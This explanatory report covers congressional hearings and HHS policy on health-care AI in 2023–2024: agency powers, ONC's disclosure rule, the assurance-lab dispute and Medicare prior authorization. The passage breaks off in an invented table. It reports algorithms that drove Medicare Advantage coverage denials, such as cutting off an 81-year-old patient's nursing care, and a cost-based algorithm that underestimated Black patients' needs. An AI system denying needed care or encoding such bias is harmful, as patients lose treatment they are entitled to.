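# Congressional hearings and oversight of HHS policy on AI in health care, 2023–2024

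## Who oversees AI in health care, and which hearings did Congress hold?

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulates medicines and medical devices, runs the public insurance program Medicare, and pays for much of the country's medical research. American hospitals, doctors and insurers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, predict which patients will get worse, draft clinical notes, and help insurers decide whether to pay for treatment. Between November 2023 and December 2024, three committees of Congress questioned how HHS was handling these tools: Senate Finance, House Energy and Commerce, and the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). They held four hearings devoted to AI, and an HHS official testified at only one.

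Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans controlled the House in this period, so each party chaired some of the hearings. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which gave HHS a list of AI tasks with deadlines. The first hearing took place nine days later.

### Which part of HHS controls what

Four HHS offices hold most of the powers relevant to AI, under laws that Congress mostly wrote for other purposes. No single office is in charge.

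The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on sale, and software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. By August 2024 the FDA had authorized about 950 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2024). Most went through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale. This process suits AI software poorly because the software may keep changing after the FDA has reviewed it. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself.

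The FDA can regulate AI software in health care only if it meets the definition of a device, which Congress narrowed in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The act excluded software for running a health care facility, supporting general wellness or keeping patient records. It also excluded some software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a doctor, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

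The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but Medicare pays less to hospitals that do not use certified records. ONC's head, Micky Tripathi, said in written testimony (HHS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) that 97% of hospitals and almost 80% of physician practices used them. Because certified software is so widely used, ONC's December 2023 rule, HTI-1, has broad reach. It requires developers of certified software to disclose how its predictive tools were built and tested. In a July 2024 reorganization, HHS gave the office department-wide responsibility for AI policy and added "Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy" to its name.

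The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes. It influences the use of AI mainly through its rules for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage for a fixed payment per member. Because the payment is fixed, insurers gain when members use less care, and many plans require approval before they will pay for care. Under a 2023 CMS rule, a plan must judge medical necessity from the individual patient's history, doctor's recommendations and notes, and a physician or other qualified professional must review any refusal. The Congressional Research Service points out that the rule doesn't mention AI. In its replies to public comments, CMS explained that plans may use algorithms to assist a decision but may not rely on them alone.

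The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces the health privacy rules and the laws against discrimination in health care. In May 2024 it issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, that covers the tools clinicians use to make decisions about patients. A hospital or practice that takes federal money must make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Many software developers are probably outside the rule, and so are tools for scheduling and billing.

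These limits leave gaps. A hospital's scheduling algorithm is administrative software, so the FDA does not review it, and OCR's 2024 rule does not cover it. Yet Tripathi's testimony cited research on racial bias in that kind of tool. In the official record of the Senate Finance Committee's February 2024 hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), the committee's chair, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, argued more broadly that HHS did not "really oversee" the systems that help decide which services patients get. That was too strong for Medicare Advantage, where the CMS rule had applied since 1 January 2024, but more accurate for hospitals' own software.

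### What Executive Order 14110 asked of HHS

An executive order can direct how a department uses its existing legal powers but cannot give it new ones. Section 8(b) of Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required HHS to set up a task force to write a strategic plan for AI in research, drug and device safety, health care delivery and financing, and public health. The plan was to contain "policies and frameworks", possibly including regulation. HHS also had to start work on quality and on an "assurance policy" for evaluating how AI tools perform before and after they reach the market. It had to create a safety program, run with voluntary patient safety organizations, to record clinical errors caused by AI and track the resulting harm. Finally, HHS was to write a strategy for regulating AI in drug development and consider how to help providers comply with non-discrimination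 law.

| Task | Deadline | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HHS AI Task Force | 90 days after the order: 28 January 2024 | White House announced it on 29 January 2024 |
| Quality strategy, including assurance policy | 180 days, to direct HHS agencies to start: 27 April 2024 | White House stated in October 2024 that agencies had met all the first year's deadlines |
| AI safety program | 365 days: 29 October 2024 | White House reported it in place on 30 October 2024 |
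| Strategic plan | 365 days after the task force began: around late January 2025 | HHS released it on 10 January 2025 |

The order gave the Secretary 180 days to instruct HHS agencies to develop a strategy on quality, but it set no date for finishing the strategy. So when members of Congress asked in 2024 who would test health AI and how, HHS had no fixed deadline for answering.

The task force's start date is known only to within a few weeks. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions*, dated 29 January 2024, lists it as established but doesn't say when. By March the group was meeting monthly. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported that its members were mostly the heads of HHS agencies, including CMS, the FDA, ONC, the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Working groups under them dealt with drugs and devices,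 research, biosecurity, public health, ethics and other subjects. Tripathi co-chaired the task force, according to The Health 202's *A conversation about the HHS plan on AI in health care*.

The evidence for the safety program is the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), an anniversary list of the administration's own successes. The list is good evidence that the program formally existed by October 2024, but it includes no count of incidents or participating hospitals, so it does little to show that the program was working.

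HHS published its nearly 200-page *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health, Human Services* (2025) ten days before the Biden administration ended. According to its disclaimer, the plan is not formal guidance and does not "modify or interpret" any legal requirement. President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*, 2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them where the law allowed (Federal Register, 2025).

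Revoking the order did not in itself repeal the agencies' rules, because those rest on statutes. Most of HHS's legally binding AI policy was also under way before Biden signed the order. OCR proposed its non-discrimination rule in August 2022, ONC proposed HTI-1 in April 2023, and CMS finished its Medicare Advantage rule that spring. The order mainly added coordination and planning.

### What each committee could ask about

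Congress divides health policy among several committees, and each tends to ask about the programs it writes laws for.

Senate rules give the Finance Committee jurisdiction over health programs created under the Social Security Act, including Medicare and Medicaid. Wyden opened the February 2024 hearing by saying it would focus on technology in those programs. The first witness, Peter Shen of the device maker Siemens Healthineers, said CMS paid inconsistently for AI-based diagnostic services. He asked for a separate payment lasting five years, a request that a committee without power over Medicare could do little about.

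The Senate HELP Committee handles public health, medical research and the laws that the FDA enforces. *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (2023), the notice for the committee's November 2023 hearing, lists as witnesses the director of a health security center, a Harvard specialist in medical data, a Kansas physician and a lawyer who works with older people in Wisconsin. The lawyer's presence shows that the limits of a committee's jurisdiction can be loose. HELP has no authority over Medicare, but its subcommittee on primary health also covers retirement security, which can allow it to hear about older patients' problems with their insurers.

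Energy and Commerce has the broadest jurisdiction of the three. In the House, it handles the FDA, public health, Medicaid and consumer data privacy. It shares Medicare with the Ways and Means Committee, which alone handles the program's hospital insurance. The Energy and Commerce health subcommittee could therefore spend a whole session on medicine. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "Understanding How AI is Changing Health Care"* (2023) lists five witnesses from hospitals, universities and companies.

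The full committee's hearing two weeks later had a much broader agenda. Its staff memo, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers data privacy, the electric grid, robocalls and cybersecurity before health care. The health pages deal with drug development, diagnosis, billing fraud and the danger that chatbots could help someone make a pathogen. None of the memo's six suggested questions is specifically about health. The hearing was the only one on AI with an HHS witness, Tripathi, who testified alongside officials from the Departments of Energy and Commerce.

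### The hearings

The last hearing in the table was a general review of the FDA, at which AI was one topic among many.

| Date | Committee | Chair | Ranking member | Witnesses | Did HHS testify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 November 2023 | Senate HELP, Subcommittee on Primary Health and Retirement Security | Ed Markey (D) | Roger Marshall (R) | Thomas Inglesby, Kenneth Mandl, Christine Huberty, Keith Sale | No |
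| 29 November 2023 | House Energy and Commerce, Subcommittee on Health | Brett Guthrie (R) | Anna Eshoo (D) | Christopher Longhurst, David Newman-Toker, Benjamin Nguyen, Michael Schlosser, Peter Shen | No |
| 13 December 2023 | House Energy and Commerce, full committee | Cathy McMorris Rodgers (R) | Frank Pallone (D) | Helena Fu (Energy), Saif Khan (Commerce), Micky Tripathi (HHS) | Yes |
| 8 February 2024 | Senate Finance | Ron Wyden (D) | Mike Crapo (R) | Peter Shen, Mark Sendak, Michelle Mello, Ziad Obermeyer, Katherine Baicker | No |
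| 22 May 2024 | House Energy and Commerce, Subcommittee on Health | Brett Guthrie (R) | Anna Eshoo (D) | Patrizia Cavazzoni, Peter Marks, Jeff Shuren (all FDA) | Yes |

The ranking member is the senior member of the minority party on a committee or subcommittee.

Congress held the two November hearings while HHS was still forming its task force, and the December hearing more than six weeks before the deadline for creating it. Tripathi could describe what HHS agencies had already done and what the department intended to do over the next year, but HHS did not yet have a plan for members to examine. It published one after that Congress had ended.

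The three FDA witnesses at the May 2024 hearing ran the agency's centers for drugs, biological products such as vaccines, and devices. AAMC, the association of US medical schools, described the hearing as a review of the FDA's regulatory work. Guthrie attacked a new FDA rule on laboratory tests in his opening remarks.

HHS Secretary Xavier Becerra also appeared before two of these committees in 2024 to defend the department's budget. He testified to Finance on 14 March and to the Energy and Commerce health subcommittee on 17 April. Neither hearing was about AI. AAMC's *HHS Secretary Becerra Testifies on FY 2025 Budget Request* lists his themes in April as drug prices, health coverage and behavioral health, but a summary could easily omit a passing question, so it doesn't show whether any member asked him about AI.

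### What force a hearing, a question or a letter has

The committees used three tools, and none of them can change an HHS policy directly.

A hearing puts an official on the public record. A committee normally invites witnesses, as with the three officials in December 2023, but it can subpoena someone who refuses. A witness who knowingly makes a false statement in a congressional investigation commits a crime, even when not under oath. An official can still answer vaguely or promise to reply later.

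After a hearing, members send witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record, and the committee prints the answers with the transcript. The answers often contain more detail than five minutes of questioning produces, but witnesses who answer late or incompletely rarely face consequences. The Senate Finance Committee's official print, dated 2026, two years after its hearing, includes written answers from all five witnesses and statements from 16 outside groups. None of the witnesses worked for HHS, so the department had no questions from that hearing to answer.

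Letters are the easiest oversight tool, since members can write to HHS at any time without a hearing. A letter has no legal force, but agencies usually reply because Congress writes the laws that govern them and because a committee chair can follow an ignored letter with a subpoena. Members of the minority party generally cannot issue subpoenas, so their letters depend more on publicity and the agency's goodwill.

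## What did HHS officials tell Congress, and why did Republicans object to assurance labs?

Micky Tripathi gave Congress its fullest account of HHS's AI policy on 13 December 2023, before the full Energy and Commerce Committee. He wrote in his submitted statement that ONC was still working on its HTI-1 rule, but announced in his shorter spoken statement that HHS had released it that morning. HHS's web copy of the testimony lists him under two titles he acquired only in 2024, Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy and acting Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. At the time of the hearing he was National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, and Secretary Becerra had also asked him to help coordinate the department's AI work.

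### What Tripathi told the committee

In *Leveraging Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation*, the published text of his spoken remarks, Tripathi called HHS officials "AI optimists" but wanted the department's approach to be "don't trust without verifying". That wording makes verification a condition of trusting a tool. Medical Economics' *HHS*, a trade report on the hearing, changed it to the more familiar but weaker "trust but verify", under which a hospital could start using a tool and check it later.

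He also told members that HHS had already launched its AI task force, which was looking at eight areas, including health care delivery, human services, and research and development. He said this more than six weeks before the White House listed the task force as established. If the one-year deadline for the strategic plan ran from mid-December 2023, HHS published the plan about four weeks late.

In his written statement, Tripathi (2023) listed five priorities for HHS: policies for adopting AI safely, standards for checking its quality, grants and contracts, public education, and greater use of AI inside HHS. Only the first two were mainly about overseeing other organizations' AI. He wrote that HHS intended to develop a "comprehensive approach" to assurance in the next 12 to 18 months, possibly supported by a safety program. The 18 months would end in June 2025, five months after the end of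 President Biden's term.

In one sentence of the statement, Tripathi said HHS was reviewing how AI fitted its existing rules and exploring where it might need additional authority from Congress. That was probably the most useful part for a committee that writes health law, but Tripathi didn't specify where HHS might need that authority, so members had nothing specific to legislate on.

He was more specific about the risks, warning that a model may fail at a hospital whose patients differ from those in its training data, and that a good model can get worse as patients, doctors' habits or record-keeping change. As an example, he cited an outside test of a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In that test, Wong and colleagues (2021) found that the model missed about two thirds of cases.

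Much of the rest of his testimony listed work under way. The National Institutes of Health had put at least $200 million into research with large data sets in fiscal year 2023, and CMS was about to begin audits under its Medicare Advantage rule. Members don't seem to have pressed him hard on any of this. Medical Economics reported that their questions covered the energy use of supercomputers, climate change, online privacy and children's phone apps. Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican and a physician, used some of his time to complain about Medicare's payments to doctors.

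### What HTI-1 required

HTI-1 was the only new binding policy Tripathi presented at the hearing. It applies to developers of certified health record software. It doesn't directly bind hospitals or AI companies that sell to them separately, but it still affects most of American medicine because certified software is so common. Tripathi told the committee that the rule would also cover areas that FDA regulation did not.

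The AI part of the rule concerns predictive tools, meaning software that learns patterns from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. A model that learned to predict heart attacks from data on a million past patients would be a predictive tool. A fixed instruction such as "offer a statin if the patient's heart risk is above 15%" would not, because people wrote it from clinical guidelines.

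A vendor that supplies a predictive tool as part of its certified software must give users up-to-date, plain-language information on 31 points, which ONC calls "source attributes" and Tripathi compared to a nutrition label. The vendor must also analyze the tool's risks, try to reduce them, set policies for how it obtains and uses data, and publish a summary of these practices. When a hospital adds a tool from another company, the record software must let the hospital store information on the same 31 points, but the record vendor doesn't have to obtain it.

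ONC built the HTI-1 rule around five principles, known as FAVES. A tool should be fair (not prejudiced for or against particular groups), appropriate (well matched to the patients and setting), valid (accurate on new data as well as the developer's own), effective (shown to be beneficial in real use) and safe (its likely benefits outweigh its likely risks). The rule sets no minimum score on any of these, so a vendor could comply while disclosing that its tool was mediocre.

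Suppose a record vendor supplies a sepsis alert. The tool below is invented, and the table condenses the 31 points to nine.

| What the vendor must disclose | Entry for the invented tool |
| --- | --- |
| Developer and funding | The record vendor, with its own money |
| Output | A score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis in the next six hours |
| Intended use | Prompts a nurse to examine an adult on a general ward |
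| Uses to avoid and known risks | Children; patients on drugs that suppress the immune system |
| Training data | 400,000 stays at three big-city teaching hospitals |
| Personal characteristics used as inputs | Age and sex, but not race |
| Performance in the vendor's own tests | Catches 80% of cases; one alert in five is correct |
| Performance in outside tests | Not available |
| Maintenance | Vendor rechecks accuracy once a year |

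A small rural hospital could learn a lot from this. If 50 of its next 1,000 ward patients develop sepsis, and the tool works as well there as in the vendor's tests, it will catch 40 of them and raise 160 false alarms, which the hospital can weigh against the number of nurses it has. But the training data came from big-city teaching hospitals, and nobody outside the company has tested the tool. The rule allows the "not available" entry. So the hospital can see the risks but still can't tell whether the alert will work on its own patients.

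### What became of HTI-1

HTI-1 took effect on 11 March 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, and vendors had to meet its AI requirements from January 2025. As of early December 2026, those requirements remain in force until 28 December.

In December 2025, ONC proposed HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria for software certification and revised seven. One revision was meant to "fully remove" the AI disclosures (ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule, issued on 26 October 2026, removed only 14 criteria (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). It still abolished the AI disclosures and the risk management requirement.

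*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a commentary on the rule, sets out several reasons ONC gave: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), but that figure covers the whole rule, not just the AI disclosures.

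A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that ONC was counting the wrong readers, because the disclosures mainly served the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP, 2026) published a letter in which an alliance warned that users would struggle to understand what they were buying and that health care would waste money on failed projects.

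The commenters seem to have the stronger argument. A purchasing committee can use a description of training data, even if a doctor on a night shift has little use for one. The opposing argument about the FDA is even weaker. Congress removed some decision-support software from the FDA's authority in 2016, and Tripathi had presented HTI-1 as a way to cover what the FDA did not. The non-discrimination rule remains, but it deals with bias, and a tool can be equally inaccurate for everyone. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 answers will have to ask for them in its contract.

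### How an assurance lab would work

Even in its strongest form, HTI-1 relied on vendors to describe their own products. An assurance lab would have someone other than the vendor check those products. Tripathi mentioned the idea only briefly in December 2023, writing under the topic of public education that HHS would "evaluate the need" for a lab project to test and validate algorithms.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a nonprofit whose founding members include Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Google and Microsoft. At the end of 2023, its leaders published a proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* for a national network of assurance labs. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes a model borrowed from other regulated industries, in which independent assessors test products against agreed standards. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, wanted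 about 30 labs, spread out so that their patient data would reflect the country's geography and population.

A lab would hold patient records that the developer had never seen, stripped of names and other identifying details. The developer would submit its model, and the lab would run it on those records and compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. The lab could report results separately for, say, older patients or Black patients, and a hospital could read the report before buying. CHAI came closest to this in May 2025, with the company BeeKeeper AI. Two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai and Morehouse, supplied patient data, and BeeKeeper provided a secure system for testing different vendors' heart failure algorithms.

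The main argument for the labs is that most hospitals can't run such tests themselves. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, told the Senate Finance Committee in February 2024 that Congress should support a network of assurance labs. She wanted the labs to develop consensus standards and give hospitals with fewer resources the expertise to evaluate AI tools.

Jeff Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, told the Energy and Commerce health subcommittee on 22 May 2024 that the FDA, too, would never have the resources to review every AI product. Fox reported his testimony in *House Health Subcommittee grills FDA leaders over med device missteps*. Shuren described the AI devices that the FDA had already authorized as fairly low-level diagnostic tools, but he expected the number of AI products to "skyrocket". He said the agency's legal framework was designed around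 hardware and didn't suit generative AI, which needs more monitoring after it goes on sale. He wanted third parties to certify AI tools, and told members that this "would require help from Congress". Tripathi had raised the possibility of new legal powers five months earlier, and Shuren now named a specific one.

### Why Republicans objected

Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican and a physician, asked Shuren at the same hearing whether the FDA would outsource certification to CHAI. She pointed out that Google and Microsoft were founding members, and that some of the coalition's leaders worked for Mayo Clinic, which she said had more than 200 AI deployments. "It does not pass the smell test," she said, and she saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or its most powerful companies, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

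Shuren answered that his center participated in CHAI as a federal liaison, as it did in other AI coalitions, and did not use it to review applications. He had told CHAI that it needed more members from the medical device industry. "They don't work for us, and we don't work for them," he said. His answer addressed the accusation as it stood in May 2024, but not who would certify products if Congress gave him the system he wanted. CHAI was an obvious candidate for that role.

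Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA in June with similar concerns. According to Fierce Healthcare, they supported CHAI's objectives but warned against handing the agency's responsibilities to a group that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. The following month, Tripathi and Troy Tazbaz, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, left CHAI's board. Neither had a vote, and Anderson's announcement described both as "federal observers", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal officials withdrawal from health AI coalition*. Tripathi said he was leaving because he had become HHS's chief AI officer and co-chair of its task force. Still, the critics had a reasonable point about appearances, because the official who led HHS's AI policy had sat for about four months on the board of the group that hoped to run the labs.

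HHS's support for the labs then grew. In September 2024, Deputy Secretary Andrea Palm announced that the administration would launch a national network of them. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare at the time that he didn't know what the announcement meant.

Four Republicans on Energy and Commerce responded with a letter to Tripathi, made public at the start of December 2024. They were Miller-Meeks, Dan Crenshaw of Texas, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who was about to become chair of the full committee, and Jay Obernolte of California, who led the House's bipartisan task force on AI. Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* describes the letter in detail. The members feared that the labs would lead to regulatory capture and stifle innovation. They were "particularly troubled" by labs that would charge fees and consist of competing companies. They questioned whether ONC had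 the legal authority to create labs that would supplement the FDA's reviews, and they asked about the purpose of HHS's July reorganization. The letter contained eleven questions, with answers due by 20 December.

The objection about competitors is the strongest of these. A startup with a new sepsis alert might have to pay for testing at a hospital that sells its own sepsis alert. The hospital could learn how the rival product works and would gain if it failed. This scenario was plausible because John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform, had said in March 2024 that Mayo had an assurance lab that tested both commercial algorithms and its own.

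Fees alone are less troubling. ONC has long relied on private bodies to test and certify health record software, and developers pay for it, but those bodies don't sell that software themselves. Congress or HHS could therefore have addressed much of the Republican objection by barring labs from testing products that compete with their owners' products, a narrower remedy than abandoning the labs.

Whether HHS had the legal authority for assurance labs depends on what role it intended them to play, which it had not explained. It would be a stretch to claim that ONC's voluntary certification program includes the power to decide which AI tools hospitals may buy. HHS would need much less authority to encourage private labs that hospitals could use or ignore.

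CHAI also had basic questions to settle. In October 2024, about 80 people from its member organizations met in Las Vegas to discuss who the labs' customers would be, who would pay, how poorer hospitals would get access to the results, and how labs would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

A spokesperson for Tripathi's office told Fox that it could not comment on the letter, and CHAI had not responded when the article appeared. The closest thing to a public reply from HHS is its strategic plan, published three weeks after the members' deadline. The plan cited the *JAMA* proposal and anticipated a "public/private approach" to quality assurance, for which HHS "may consider" new rules. Anderson has since responded to the charge of capture in general terms. He told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI wants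 to build trust through transparency, and that people mistake this for an attempt to be a regulator or gatekeeper.

### What happened to the labs after January 2025

CHAI gave up on the network early in President Trump's second term, before the new administration attacked it. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that no single event prompted the decision, but he recalled talking to one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models. He concluded that hospitals cared more about monitoring a tool after buying it than about testing it beforehand, and he now calls the lab plan a misstep. CHAI said nothing publicly about the change until June 2025, when it began to promote companies that help hospitals manage their AI. That month Anderson told members that the labs were "not dead".

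Accounts differ on whether any labs opened. Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* reports that CHAI established two. Fierce Healthcare describes only the BeeKeeper partnership as resembling a lab. On either account, CHAI never built the national network.

HHS rejected the idea in October 2025. Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary wrote in the *Washington Examiner* that the department would not let CHAI or any other private group act as "an implicitly government-backed regulator" and would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs. Miller-Meeks had made a similar argument 17 months earlier, but O'Neill and Makary also charged that CHAI's ties to the Biden administration made it incapable of impartiality. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called the group a "cartel". Anderson said the attack surprised him because CHAI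 had met HHS agencies several times that year at the administration's request. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition, though Anderson says no hospitals did.

In December 2025, the month it proposed ending the AI disclosures, ONC asked the public how HHS could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the request covered evaluation, liability and payment, so HHS has not dropped the question of who should test these tools. For now, private groups are taking on some of this work. URAC and the Consumer Technology Association have announced certification programs for health AI. The American Heart Association is developing a lab with the company Dandelion Health to test predictive tools for cardiovascular and related diseases, a small part of what CHAI had hoped to cover.

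## What harms and benefits did outside witnesses report?

Christine Huberty, a lawyer who gives free help to older people in Wisconsin, described the most detailed case of harm. On 8 November 2023, she told the HELP subcommittee about a client she called Jim, whose insurer relied on an algorithm to predict how long he would need to recover.

### Jim's case and what it can prove

In testimony in the Senate HELP Committee's hearing record, Huberty described Jim, an 81-year-old having chemotherapy for lymphoma who was hospitalized with pneumonia caused by COVID-19. His doctors wanted him to have at least 30 days of daily therapy in a skilled nursing facility. His Medicare Advantage insurer used a contractor whose software compared him with millions of other patients and predicted a stay of 14.2 to 17.8 days. On day 16, the insurer refused further coverage, effective two days later.

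Jim went home on day 25 because he was afraid of the bills. He couldn't climb the three stairs to his house, and he needed at least one person's help to get out of bed. His family helped him appeal twice, and he eventually won.

The contractors argued that the prediction was only a guide and that human reviewers made the final decisions. Huberty replied that, if so, people who had never met Jim had ignored his medical records, which included the words "Currently not safe to return home with wife". Coverage ended almost exactly when the software predicted, which supports her suspicion, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

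Huberty said the algorithm was producing "hundreds of thousands of incorrect denials". She said that 30.8 million people had Jim's type of insurance and that her agency, which used to see one or two cases like his a year, now saw one or two a week. In her written statement, she cited reports that patients appeal only 1% of denials and win 75% of those appeals.

She didn't show her calculation, but these figures can produce a total of that size. One or two cases a week is roughly 50 to 100 a year. Wisconsin has just under 2% of the US population, so the same rate nationwide would mean about 3,000 to 6,000 cases. If only one in 100 denied patients appeals, the total is 300,000 to 600,000 denials a year, three quarters of which would be wrong.

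The weak point in this calculation is the 1% appeal rate, which came from a 2018 report by the HHS inspector general on denials of all kinds. The health research group KFF found that patients or providers appealed about 10% of denied requests for prior authorization (approval before treatment) in 2022. At that rate, the same calculation gives tens of thousands of wrong denials. Patients who appeal also probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 75% success rate may be too high for the rest.

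In an April 2022 audit, the inspector general tested denials more directly by reviewing 250 refused requests for prior authorization and 250 refused payments from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Reviewers found that 13% of the requests and 18% of the payments met Medicare's coverage rules. For the requests, that would be about 85,000 a year across every kind of care. The audit may have missed cases like Jim's, where an insurer cuts off a stay already under way, but it gives little support to a figure of hundreds of thousands for one algorithm.

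There is better evidence that denials of Jim's kind of care were increasing. In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, based on insurers' documents. UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. The staff did not establish how many of these refusals were wrong or how many an algorithm had caused. Huberty was probably right that the problem was widespread and growing, but nobody has shown that it was as large as she said.

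### The Medicare Advantage rule

The CMS rule requiring insurers to judge each case individually and have a professional review refusals took effect in January 2024, too late to apply to Jim's case. An insurer would now violate that rule if it ended a patient's coverage only because a predicted number of days had passed.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told the Senate Finance Committee in February 2024 that the rule left too much undefined. In her written statement, she asked how much freedom reviewers must have to overrule an algorithm and whether insurers must disclose how it makes predictions. A plan could employ doctors to approve whatever the software recommends and still claim that a human had reviewed each case.

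As an example, she said reviewers at another insurer spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. In later written answers, she identified the insurer as Cigna and the figure as an allegation in a lawsuit. Cigna's algorithm did not use AI, but the example still supports her point, since a reviewer can't read a medical record in 1.2 seconds.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said CMS should prohibit Medicare Advantage insurers from using AI in coverage decisions until the agency could verify that the algorithms followed Medicare's rules. Her office described this as a call for a ban in *At Hearing, Warren Calls Out Medicare Advantage Insurers* (2024). Her proposal would shift the burden of proof from patients, who now have to appeal, to insurers.

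Warren supported her demand with the inspector general's finding that nearly one in five payment denials broke Medicare's rules. This is weak evidence about AI, because the auditors blamed most of those denials on human error and faults in claims processing. She also cited a more relevant investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare pressed employees to follow the predictions of NaviHealth, a company it bought in 2020. Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna faced lawsuits alleging that they used algorithms to deny claims improperly.

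CMS did not impose a ban, but it promised more audits in 2024, and late that year it proposed an additional requirement that plans using AI provide care equitably. The Trump administration left that proposal out of its final rule in April 2025, though it confirmed that patients can appeal decisions made during treatment. The 2023 rule therefore remained the main federal limit on insurers' algorithms going into 2026, and CMS still had not defined meaningful review.

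### CMS starts using AI itself

On 1 January 2026, CMS brought a similar system into traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorization. Its pilot, WISeR, requires advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies can earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim.

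CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Two years earlier, witnesses had described weaknesses in both safeguards. Mello had asked what counts as a review, and the penalty has little effect if most patients don't appeal.

Federal officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorization "horrendous". Hanson reported that between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS and obtained these letters and other records. The group's article *New Records Reveal Problems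 with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says the records showed widespread delays and included reports of harm to patients.

Researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota found significant declines in use of the services covered by the pilot, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The decline alone doesn't show whether the pilot cut wasteful procedures, as CMS wanted, or harmed patients by cutting procedures they needed.

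The pilot has survived opposition in Congress so far. In June, a House committee took a step toward blocking it (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July, the Senate voted along party lines to defeat a Democratic attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

### How an algorithm disadvantaged Black patients

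Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency physician and professor at Berkeley, told the Finance Committee about a different harm. Hospitals and insurers run programs that give extra help to patients with complicated illnesses, such as nurses who check on them at home. Many chose the patients with algorithms that were supposed to find the people with the greatest health needs but actually predicted who would cost the most.

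Cost is a poor measure of need because some sick people get little care. They may live far from a clinic, be unable to take time off work, or face discrimination from doctors. On average, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. An algorithm can therefore predict Black patients' costs correctly and still underestimate how much help they need.

Suppose a program accepts anyone whose predicted cost is at least $9,000 a year. The patients and amounts below are invented.

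| Patient | Chronic conditions | Spending per condition | Predicted cost | Accepted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
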